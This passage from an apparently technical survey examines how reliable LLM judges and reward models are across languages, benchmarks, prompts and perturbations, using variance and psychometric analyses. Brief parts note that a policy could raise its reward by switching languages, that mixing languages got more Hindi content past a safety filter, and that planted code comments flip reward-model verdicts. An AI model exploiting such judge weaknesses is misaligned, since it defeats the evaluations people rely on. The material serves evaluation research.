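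Verdicts on violence were more consistent across languages. All six judges had an alpha of at least 0.86 on every language comparison about refusals. Cultural sensitivity was the least consistent criterion for most judges, and a manual reading of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations in English and Hindi showed that the model defined the term differently in the two languages.

The judges disagreed with one another even more than each disagreed with itself. Alpha across the six judges was −0.04 for the safety of the English regulated advice, compared with 0.60 for the violent requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the advice on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it at all, while most of the others accepted it. A majority vote would not settle a dispute about what "safe" means. The study has no gold labels, so it doesn't show which judge was right. It also left the temperature at each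 provider's default, so some of the differences between languages are noise.

Few published studies check for any of this. A 2026 review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mention LLM judging. Only 33 used a judge in multilingual or low-resource settings, and only one of those combined verdicts from several judges. The review counts a judge as validated if the study compared it with human or gold labels in at least one language, so a "validated" judge may not have been checked in the languages where it was weakest.

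### Reward models across languages

The standard test for reward models outside English is *M-RewardBench* (2024), which translates RewardBench and covers 23 languages. It found that reward models did significantly worse outside English, but better when the translation was good and the language had more resources. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, beats the original M-RewardBench baselines. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong et al., 2025) found that reward models trained on English scored 3 to 4% higher on a multilingual RewardBench than models trained on the target language.

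These figures are all pairwise accuracies, which don't show whether a model scores every answer higher in one language than in another. Suppose a reward model gives a good answer 1 and a bad one −1 in English, and adds 1.5 to every score in Hindi. It ranks the pair correctly in both languages. But a filter that accepts every answer scoring above 0 would reject the bad answer in English and accept it in Hindi, where it scores 0.5.

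*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used parallel data in 23 languages and found that four scalar reward models and four LLM judges tended to score the same content higher in lower-resource languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic got some of the highest scores, and English, French and Italian some of the lowest. The LLM judges' average scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. For the reward models, a language's average score had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its share of web text.

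The team then set one acceptance threshold, the median score, for all languages. Pairwise accuracy was mostly above 90%, but acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. On safety items, one Skywork reward model's pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For one loaded question about free speech, it preferred the better answer in both languages, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

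If a judge shifts the scores of all answers in a language by the same amount, best-of-N sampling is unaffected as long as all N answers are in the same language, because their ranking doesn't change. The shift does matter when a filter uses a fixed threshold, or when the policy can raise its reward by switching languages.

Separate filtering thresholds for each language can work only if the system identifies the language correctly. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the resulting texts as English. The lower English threshold then applied to them, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

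The cause of the shift is uncertain. Scores tended to be higher when the underlying model assigned the text a lower probability, which suggests that models are more lenient when uncertain. But language still predicted the score after the team controlled for this. Two later judges had the same bias, with acceptance gaps of 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on.

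A simple check is to apply the parallel-data test to the judge's accept-or-reject decisions. Testers can also compare its scores directly, as *MM-Eval* (2024) does with an index of how uniformly a model scores the same content across languages.

The best judge in one language may not be the best in another. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) ranked five judges in each of seven languages on M-RewardBench items. The rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.43 between languages, which means that two languages put a given pair of judges in the same order about 72% of the time. The paper's statistical correction raised the correlation to 0.90. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested 22 judges that take images as input and found that neither size nor architecture was a good predictor of which would perform well across languages.

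### Rankings that change between benchmarks

Changing the task can change how judges rank, even within English. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by kappa on each of three benchmarks, and eleven moved by at least four places. Based on the kappas in their table, the largest change was 15 places, for Llama 3.3 70B, which fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Their results section also gives 15, but their abstract gives 14 and their discussion has the same judge falling to 19th. They name two judges as staying in the top three on every benchmark, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, since Claude Opus 4.6 was fourth on RewardBench.

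| Judge | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench kappa (rank) | RewardBench kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Across the full set of ranks, JudgeBench and RewardBench order the judges similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but MT-Bench's correlation with each of them is about 0.5. MT-Bench's labels record which answer people preferred, and its kappas also depend on how each judge handles ties.

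Ranks make the instability look larger than it is, though. The 21 judges' kappas span 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 points on JudgeBench. With 2,391 comparisons, each MT-Bench kappa has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. Only 3.5 points separate the 5th judge from the 17th, so much of the order in the middle could change with a different sample of questions. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals because they used every item in each benchmark, but a developer wants to know how a judge will do on other items.

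The kappas are more informative than the 15 places. Llama 3.3 70B and MiniMax M2.7 scored nearly the same on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench one had a kappa of 0.283 and the other 0.715. A developer who compared them only on MT-Bench would have missed that difference. Norman and colleagues recommend testing every judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

### Two local judges on five kinds of question

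A judge can give almost identical scores each time it repeats a task, whatever the task, and still be useful on only some tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small models that run on a user's own computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They scored 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. The answers came from a very small language model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and covered 100 questions in five categories. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.97.

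Llama 3 8B gave the identical score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were much lower, and varied by category:

| Category, 60 answers each | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
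| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| All 300 answers | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The overall correlations describe neither judge well. Qwen 2.5 7B's scores correlate fairly closely with human scores on factual questions and hardly at all on writing. The better judge for maths is also the worse one for instruction following.

Sixty answers is a small sample. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval around Llama's 0.03 runs from about −0.23 to 0.28, and the interval around Qwen's 0.68 runs from 0.51 to 0.80. The true intervals are probably wider because each question contributed three answers. The contrast between the best and worst categories is still convincing, but the sample is too small to rank the weak ones reliably.

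Correlation also depends on how much the answers vary. If GPT-2 got nearly every maths problem wrong, the human scores would be bunched together and even a fair judge could have a low correlation. But Llama's maths scores also differed from the human average by 36 points, its largest error in any category, so its problem there isn't only a narrow range of answers. Across all categories, it scored answers 23 points too high on average.

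### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose a test has 900 English items and 100 Telugu items, and a developer is choosing between two judges.

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 900 English items | 92% | 87% |
| Accuracy on 100 Telugu items | 50% | 87% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 items | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Average of the two groups | 71% | 87% |

Judge C has the higher overall accuracy, but its pairwise choices in Telugu are about as accurate as random guessing. Telugu items make up a tenth of the test, so a 42-point drop there lowers overall accuracy by only 4.2 points. Giving each group equal weight reveals the problem here, but with 20 languages, the same drop in one group would lower the average by only about two points, so a report has to show each group's accuracy separately.

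A judge's average accuracy in a language can also hide large differences between tasks. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3 4B on a fifth of M-RewardBench. Without reasoning, its average accuracy was between 70% and 80% in every language, but it scored 94% on ordinary chat and 56% on Chat Hard, where the difference between responses is subtle. Switching on reasoning raised the overall average from 75.6% to 84.5%. Accuracy rose by 20 points on reasoning tasks and 11 on Chat Hard, and didn't change on ordinary chat. With reasoning on, the model still averaged 82% in Hebrew but scored only 58% on Chat Hard in that language.

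Splitting the results this finely can make a judge look weak in some groups by chance. Twenty-three languages and four categories make 92 groups. If a judge were truly 85% accurate in all of them and each group had 25 items, its lowest group score would typically be about 65%. A tester who finds a low score should therefore test the judge on new items from that group before concluding that it fails there.

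## Separating a judge's bias from its random variation

Testing a judge on new items can show whether a low score was due to chance, but it can't remove a bias. Extra calls, questions and judges reduce different parts of the error, so a developer who wants more trustworthy scores needs to know how much of the error is bias and how much is random.

### Mean squared error

Let *T* be the score that a system deserves and *X̄* the average score that an evaluation gives it. If a tester ran the evaluation many times with fresh questions and fresh calls, the average squared error would be

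E[(*X̄* − *T*)²] = (E[*X̄*] − *T*)² + Var(*X̄*),

which is bias² + variance. Suppose a system deserves 7.0, the judge gives it 7.6 on average, and single scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 100 questions, bias² is 0.36 and the variance is 1.5²/100 = 0.0225. With 1,000 questions, bias² is still 0.36 and the variance is 0.00225. Ten times the work has removed about 5% of the error.

| What the tester adds | What shrinks | What remains |
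|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls on the same answer | Noise between calls | Luck in the choice of questions and answers; all bias |
| New answers to the same questions | Noise between calls and differences between answers | Luck in the choice of questions; all bias |
| New questions | All random variation | All bias |
| More judges | Noise between calls and biases that differ between judges | Luck in the choice of questions and answers; biases that the judges share |

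A judge's leniency can count as bias or variance, depending on what changes when the tester repeats the evaluation. If the same judge scores every repetition, its leniency is a bias. If the tester picks a judge at random each time, differences in leniency between judges make the results vary, so leniency appears as variance.

### The CyclicJudge model

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, treat the judge as a random pick from a fixed panel. They write the score that judge ℓ gives to a system's *j*-th answer to question *i* as

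*X*ᵢⱼℓ = μ + αᵢ + βᵢⱼ + γℓ + εᵢⱼℓ.

- μ is the average score that the whole panel would give the system.
- αᵢ is the scenario term. It is positive for questions on which the system does better than usual.
- βᵢⱼ is the generation term, the difference between one answer and the system's other answers to the same question.
- γℓ is the judge offset, the distance between one judge's average score and the panel's. The offsets add up to zero by definition.
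- εᵢⱼℓ is the residual. It contains noise between calls and any habit of a judge that depends on the question.

The experiment used five models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model wrote ten answers to each of the 80 MT-Bench questions and, as a judge, scored all five models' answers from 1 to 10.

Qwen's answers received average scores of 8.02 from Qwen itself, 8.39 from Llama, 6.09 from GPT-5.2, 7.16 from Gemini and 5.99 from Claude. The panel's average is 7.13, so the judges' offsets from it are 0.89, 1.26, −1.04, 0.03 and −1.14. The average of the squared offsets is about 0.95. The paper's estimate of the judge variance is 0.947, which includes a small correction for noise.

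With *n* questions, *m* answers per question and *K* judges from a panel of *K*ₜₒₜ, the variance of the system's average score is

Var(*X̄*) = σ²_α/*n* + σ²_β/(*nm*) + σ²_ε/(*nmK*) + (σ²_γ/*K*) × (*K*ₜₒₜ − *K*)/(*K*ₜₒₜ − 1).

The number of questions divides every term except the last. The last fraction is 1 when the tester uses one judge and 0 when the tester uses the whole panel. It is 0 for the whole panel because the offsets cancel.

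Qwen's scenario, generation and residual variances are 1.530, 0.266 and 1.486. With 80 questions, one answer each and one judge, the random terms add up to (1.530 + 0.266 + 1.486)/80 = 0.041. The judge term is 0.947, about 96% of the total. The table applies the formula to other designs.

| Design for scoring Qwen | Random terms | Judge term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 questions, 1 judge | 0.041 | 0.947 | 0.99 |
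| 800 questions, 1 judge | 0.004 | 0.947 | 0.98 |
| 80 questions, 2 judges | 0.032 | 0.355 | 0.62 |
| 80 questions, all 5 judges | 0.026 | 0 | 0.16 |

Ten times as many questions hardly change the standard error, while a second judge reduces it by more than a third.

But the 96% figure overstates the danger to a ranking, because a judge that adds half a point to every system doesn't change the order. The paper's 25 average scores (five systems, five judges) imply that about 60% of the judge variance comes from judges being equally lenient or strict with all five systems. The other 40% or so can change the order. GPT-5.2 ranked itself first, Llama ranked Claude first, and Qwen, which the panel ranked last, tied itself with Gemini for first.

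### Rotating the judges

Scoring every answer with all five judges takes five times as many calls as using one. Zhu and colleagues instead propose a round-robin, in which the tester shuffles the questions and assigns them to the judges in turn, so that the first judge scores questions 1, 6, 11 and so on. With 80 questions, each judge scores 16. Each judge's offset enters the average equally often, so the offsets cancel, and the evaluation still takes only 80 calls.

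For Qwen this lowers the variance from 0.988 to 0.041 and the standard error from 0.99 to 0.20. Most of that gain comes from not having one judge score every question. If the tester drew a judge at random for each question, the judge term would shrink to 0.947/80 = 0.012 and the total would be 0.053. Rotating the judges evenly removes that 0.012. Without shuffling, a list sorted by topic could give one judge most of the maths questions.

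The team also drew 5,000 random subsamples of the MT-Bench data for each method and measured how often the method put a different model first than the full panel did. With five calls per question, a single judge scores five different answers, the full panel scores one answer five times, and the rotation gives each of five answers to a different judge.

| Method | Top model differs, 5 calls per question | Top model differs, 50 calls per question |
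|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51.3% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each answer | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| All five judges on each answer | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20.0% | 0.2% |

Rotation does better than the full panel with the same number of calls because it covers more answers. The single judge's rate stays near 50% even with more calls. By average score, two of the five judges prefer a different winner from the panel's, and Qwen has a tie for first, so picking a judge at random gives the wrong winner about (1 + 1 + ½)/5 = 50% of the time.

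These rates depend on how close the systems' scores are. The panel gave Gemini 8.75 and GPT-5.2 8.72, so the winner treated as correct led by 0.03 points. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health conversations, using a single judge changed the winner in 20% of subsamples, while the three methods with several judges never changed it.

A developer can't measure a judge's offset once and subtract it everywhere. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

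### Errors that the whole panel shares

Rotation recovers the panel's average, which may be wrong. If all five judges gave long answers an extra point, that point would be part of μ. The judges would agree, the offsets would be zero, and no calculation on their scores could reveal the error.

Gold labels can. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on every item and calculated the average correlation φ̄ between two judges' errors. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

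*n*_eff = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄].

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

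Some of this correlation may come from the labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and when several judges share a defensible minority reading, the method counts it as a shared error. But RewardBench pairs gave a similar figure of 2.0. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges on RewardBench pairs had an average error correlation of 0.206, making them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. The loss of information therefore varies with the panel, but both panels provided far less than the same number of independent judges would.

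Kohli found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel in every condition. This comparison favours the single judge, because identifying the best judge requires labels. Without labels, a panel still protects against picking the worst judge.

### Generalizability theory

CyclicJudge applies generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed to separate several sources of error at once. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, describe the theory's two stages. A G study estimates how much variance comes from each source, such as raters or tasks. A D study uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be. They applied the theory to 120 essays by learners of Chinese, which two people and seven AI models had scored. The human scores were more reliable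 overall than the AI scores, and combining the two improved reliability.

Anand uses the same method to ask how well judges tell systems apart. Let σ²ₛ be the variance between systems, σ²ₛᵢ the variance from systems doing better on some items than on others, and σ²ₛⱼ the variance from judges disagreeing about which systems are better. With *n*ᵢ items, *n*ⱼ judges and *n*ᵣ repeated calls, reliability is

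Eρ² = σ²ₛ / [σ²ₛ + σ²ₛᵢ/*n*ᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/*n*ⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)].

A judge's uniform leniency doesn't affect comparisons between systems when the same judge scores all of them, because it cancels out. As the number of items grows, every error term shrinks toward zero except σ²ₛⱼ/*n*ⱼ, where σ²ₛⱼ is the variance from judges favoring particular systems and *n*ⱼ is the number of judges. With one judge, reliability therefore can't exceed σ²ₛ/(σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ), where σ²ₛ is the variance from real differences between systems.

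Anand measured this ceiling for MT-Bench questions, scored from 0 to 5 with a general rubric. It was 0.600 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and 0.798 for the six current models among them. To reach the conventional target of 0.8 with 30 questions, a tester would need 25 judges like those in the full panel, or five like the current models. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the judges it covers.

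Changing the prompt can reduce the need for more judges. When Anand switched from the general rubric to MT-Bench's own prompt, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to three.

The same variance terms give the smallest difference between two systems that a test can detect, about 1.96√(2σ²_δ), where σ²_δ is the sum of the error terms in the formula. For one judge and all 80 MT-Bench questions, this threshold was 0.54 points on the five-point range. Anand collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, and all were below the threshold, with a median of 0.17 points on the same range. The threshold may be too strict for many of them, because it comes from 42 varied systems and the nine-judge panel, whereas papers often compare two versions of one model, on which judges may disagree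 less.

Leaving out the judge term also makes confidence intervals misleading. A tester who counted only the random terms would report Qwen's MT-Bench score to within ±0.40 with 80 questions and ±0.13 with 800, although a typical judge is almost a full point from the panel's average. More questions would narrow the interval without moving it towards that average. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% intervals on Chatbot Arena data missed the true value more often as the sample grew.

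Messing also split the variance of an average safety score over 141 responses. The choice among three judges accounted for 43.8%, judges' differing reactions to particular responses for 16.7%, and their differing reactions to prompt wording for 12.4%. Wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%. Moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Three judges are too few to estimate judge variance precisely, but the three judge-related terms still made up 68% to 83% of the variance when Messing dropped any one judge.

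How much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the texts can depend heavily on the quality being scored. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts on several qualities. Differences between the texts explained 34.4% of the variation in scores on average, but 74% for sentiment.

Caching can also distort the estimates. At first, the service Anand used to access the models returned the same stored response for 99.8% of repeated calls, which would have made the noise between calls appear to be zero.

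### McDonald's omega

Generalizability studies need several judges or prompts. Some researchers have instead borrowed coefficients from psychological testing that reduce one judge's reliability to a single number. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, use McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation in a set of combined scores comes from one trait that all the scores reflect:

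ω = (Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢᵢ + 2Σθᵢⱼ].

Here each score comes from one repeated call to the judge. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly call *i* reflects the shared judgment, θᵢᵢ is that call's error variance, and θᵢⱼ is the covariance between the errors of calls *i* and *j*, which is zero if the errors are independent.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty took 55 questions from three benchmarks and collected answers from five small open models. Three judges with seven or eight billion parameters then picked the best of the five answers, 100 times per question at each of five temperatures. A common rule of thumb calls an omega above 0.9 excellent, above 0.7 acceptable and below 0.5 unacceptable. Above temperature 0, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, with no consistent relation to temperature. At temperature 0 it was 1 for every judge, because all 100 outputs were identical. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty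 rightly warn that uncertainty remains at temperature 0 even though the perfect score hides it.

The values between 0.42 and 0.80 are hard to interpret. Omega describes the combined result of all the calls, so it rises with their number. If every call has the same loading and the errors are independent, the formula simplifies to

ω = *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*],

where *r* is the correlation between two calls. With 100 calls, an omega of 0.70 would require a correlation of only 0.02, which would mean that the judges chose almost at random even at a temperature of 0.25. That is implausible, so the study may have used another version of omega. Another possible cause is that omega needs numbers, whereas these verdicts were letters from A to E in an arbitrary order. The MT-Bench values are especially uncertain, because the team drew one question from each of that benchmark's eight categories.

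The same formula can explain a result that the paper presents as surprising. In a simpler task, the judges saw the correct answer and marked a model's answers as correct or incorrect. Omega was 0.99, yet the model's measured accuracy varied by up to 1% in either direction between runs. If that test also used 100 calls, an omega of 0.99 would require a correlation of only about 0.5 between any two calls. A high omega over many calls therefore doesn't mean that a single call is dependable.

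### Item response theory

Item response theory models an exam result as the product of two things, the student's ability and the properties of the question. Applied to judging, it can separate the quality of an answer from the habits of whoever rates it. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes one version, the many-facet Rasch model, which gives each rater a severity term. The log-odds of a rating of *k* rather than *k* − 1 are

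θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where θ is the level of the quality being rated, δ the difficulty of the criterion, α the rater's severity and τₖ the height of that step on the scale. The severity term plays the same part as the judge offset in CyclicJudge. Sunkavalli treated the LLM judges in the essay study as raters in this sense.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, study one judge at a time and vary its prompt. They use the original prompt and three altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms for five words. The answers take the place of students and the prompt versions take the place of exam questions. In their graded response model, the probability that answer *j* gets a rating of at least *k* under prompt *p* is

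P(*Y*ₚⱼ ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)]).

The answer's quality θⱼ is the same for every prompt version. The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which the answer has a 50% chance of being rated *k* or higher, and αₚ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality near the threshold. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 and αₚ is 2. If the threshold for a rating of 4 is 0.5, the answer has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a typo in the prompt raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%.

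The paper derives two scores from the fitted model. For the prompt-variation score, *C*_V, the team calculates the variance in estimated quality among answers with the same rating, then averages it over the ratings for each prompt version. *C*_V is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean. For example, averages of 0.28, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32 give a *C*_V of about 0.05. A judge passes if its *C*_V is 0.10 or below.

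Marginal reliability is

ρ = Var(θ̂) / [Var(θ̂) + average uncertainty of the estimates],

where Var(θ̂) is the variance of the estimated qualities and the uncertainty is also a variance. If these are 0.7 and 0.3, reliability is 0.7, the lowest value that the paper treats as acceptable.

Choi and colleagues tested seven judges at temperature 0, and no judge passed both cut-offs on every criterion. When judging summaries, GPT-4o passed on relevance, consistency and fluency but failed on coherence, with a *C*_V of 0.29. Judges of generated images had high reliability, from 0.80 to 0.96, but all failed on prompt variation, with *C*_V from 0.16 to 1.32. Every judge failed when rating whether a dialogue was understandable, with reliabilities from 0.34 to 0.53.

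*C*_V can miss an important kind of sensitivity, in which every score shifts by the same amount. If a typing error made the judge rate every answer exactly one point lower, answers that shared a rating would still share one, and the variance within each group would not change, so *C*_V would be zero. A tester should also check the thresholds in the fitted model, which would show the shift.

Neither score tests validity, so the paper compares the judge with human ratings in a second phase. One of its measures, the Wasserstein distance, is how far the judge's distribution of estimated qualities would have to move to match the human distribution. This measure does not match individual answers, so the distributions could be identical even if the judge gave the human ratings to the wrong answers. The paper's answer-by-answer correlations are more informative. They were between 0.2 and 0.5 for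 text and near zero for images.

### A coefficient that describes the test set

Louis Yiven Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that some of these borrowed coefficients measure the test set as much as the judge. The main example is KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures whether the yes-or-no items on a test tend to rise and fall together:

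KR-20 = [*K*/(*K* − 1)] × [1 − Σ*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*s*²].

*K* is the number of items, *p*ⱼ the share of "yes" verdicts on item *j*, and *s*² the variance of the total scores.

Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten points it might contain. Because Zhu chose which points went into each answer, the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked which points each answer contained. It gave usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of their points. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones.

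The low value for perfect marking follows from the formula. The answers contained 5.51 of the ten points on average, so *p*ⱼ was about 0.55 and the sum of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) was about 2.47. The totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance was 4.67. KR-20 is therefore about (10/9) × (1 − 2.47/4.67) = 0.52. All of these figures come from the answers rather than the judge, so a marker that never made a mistake would still rate as "poor" by the rule of thumb for omega.

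In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in completeness. As those differences grew, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68. At the low end, each point was equally likely to appear in every answer, so the totals differed only by chance. The variance of the totals then roughly equals the sum of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ), and KR-20 is close to zero however well the judge marks. KR-20 depends on how large the real differences between answers are relative to error, so it falls when the answers are similar, an effect psychologists call range restriction.

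The judge's errors affect KR-20, but a reader can't separate their effect from the test's. A simulated judge with a 10% error rate produced a KR-20 of 0.451 on one test set, and one with a 20% error rate produced 0.457 on a more varied set. The pattern of errors also matters. Independent errors at Claude Haiku 4.5's rates would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470 on average, but its actual errors clustered within answers, which raised it again. The values 0.522 and 0.523 are therefore close partly by coincidence, as Zhu acknowledges, and their closeness doesn't prove that judge errors have no effect on KR-20.

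Zhu found similar problems in two measures that look like the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. For pass marks from four to seven points, the judge made the correct decision on 90% to 96% of answers. Yet even error-free marking scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index of generalizability theory, because the index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. Error-free marking scored 0.75 to 0.85 under the Livingston–Lewis method, which treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list and counts chance variation in that sample as error.

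### What the criticism means for prompt-variation tests

KR-20 is calculated from one judge and one prompt, so its data can't show how verdicts change when the judge or prompt changes. Because Choi and colleagues varied the prompt, their thresholds and *C*_V do contain information about the judge, and this part of Zhu's criticism doesn't apply to them.

The criticism does apply to how they interpret marginal reliability. They write that a low value suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". But the value also falls when the tested answers are similar in quality, because marginal reliability compares real differences between answers with uncertainty. With a fixed cut-off of 0.7, a good judge could fail on answers of similar quality while a worse one passes on a more varied set. Comparing judges on the same answers is fairer, although errors that a judge repeats can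 still raise its marginal reliability.

Their follow-up test supports this. GPT-4o's reliability in rating the naturalness of dialogue rose from 0.57 on a three-point scale to 0.95 on a five-point scale. The increase came from the finer scale recording more information, not from the model becoming more capable. The dialogue criterion that every judge failed used a yes-or-no scale, which may explain much of that failure.

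The only thing omega measures about the judge is its random variation between calls. Because omega is a ratio, it also depends on how much the answers differ.

### Data that isolate the judge

Gold labels give the most direct evidence. With them, Zhu's test found that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Almost all its errors were too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. These rates leave out the 30 answers without usable verdicts. Zhu's artificial answers also repeated the checklist sentences word for word, so errors would probably be more common on ordinary answers.

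A tester can estimate how much variance the wording of the judging instruction adds to the scores by rewording it while keeping the answers and checklist fixed. This requires no labels. Zhu proposes doing this with 210 answers and three wordings. The method works even for a judge that always gives an answer the same score under one wording. In a simulation of such a judge, the average estimate of the wording variance was 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175. But individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, larger than the true value, so three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. Zhu has not yet run the study on a real judge.

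Rewording a judge's prompt can't establish that the judge is accurate, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would give the same verdicts however the prompt was worded. Comparing several judges' scores on the same answers would reveal that preference only if some of the judges didn't share it.

A tester can check the coefficients on a small labelled sample by calculating each one from the judge's verdicts and again from the gold labels for the same answers. If both calculations give 0.52, that value is no reason to reject the judge.

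## Testing reward models with rewritten answers, retraining and stated reasons

A scalar reward model has no judging instruction to reword. It automatically passes the order test because it scores each answer separately, and the repeat test because it computes the score without sampling, so a second call returns the same number apart from rounding.

To see whether a reward model is reliable, a tester has to change something, such as the wording of the answers or the random seed for training. Generative reward models also state reasons, which a tester can compare with the reasons people give.

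### Rewriting the answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases, and the rest target code, maths or safety questions.

The test compares rankings because a rewrite can justifiably change a score. For example, wrapping an answer in ten quotation marks keeps its meaning but worsens its style. If both answers get the quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

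The team tested ten of the top models on RewardBench in December 2024, seven scalar and three generative. The table shows the accuracy of three scalar models before and after some of the changes.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | QRM 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 75% → 65% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 75% → 81% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 75% → 55% |
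| Maths answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 55% → 53% |
| "# bad" added to both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 70% → 91% |
| "# bad" added to the right program, "# good" to the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 70% → 18% |

In RewardBench's maths items, the correct answer always puts its result in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping these formats lowered Skywork's accuracy by 22 points, so at least a fifth of its verdicts depended on the format. The most accurate scalar model on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

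However, the drop in accuracy can hide instability. If a share *b* of the verdicts go from right to wrong and a share *g* go from wrong to right, the drop is *b* − *g*, but the share of verdicts that changed is *b* + *g*. QRM's accuracy rose by 21 points when both programs got the comment "# bad", so at least 21% of its verdicts changed because of a comment that should have made no difference. The drop also tends to be small when accuracy is already near 50%, as it was for QRM on the swapped maths formats. Testers should therefore also report the share of verdicts that changed.

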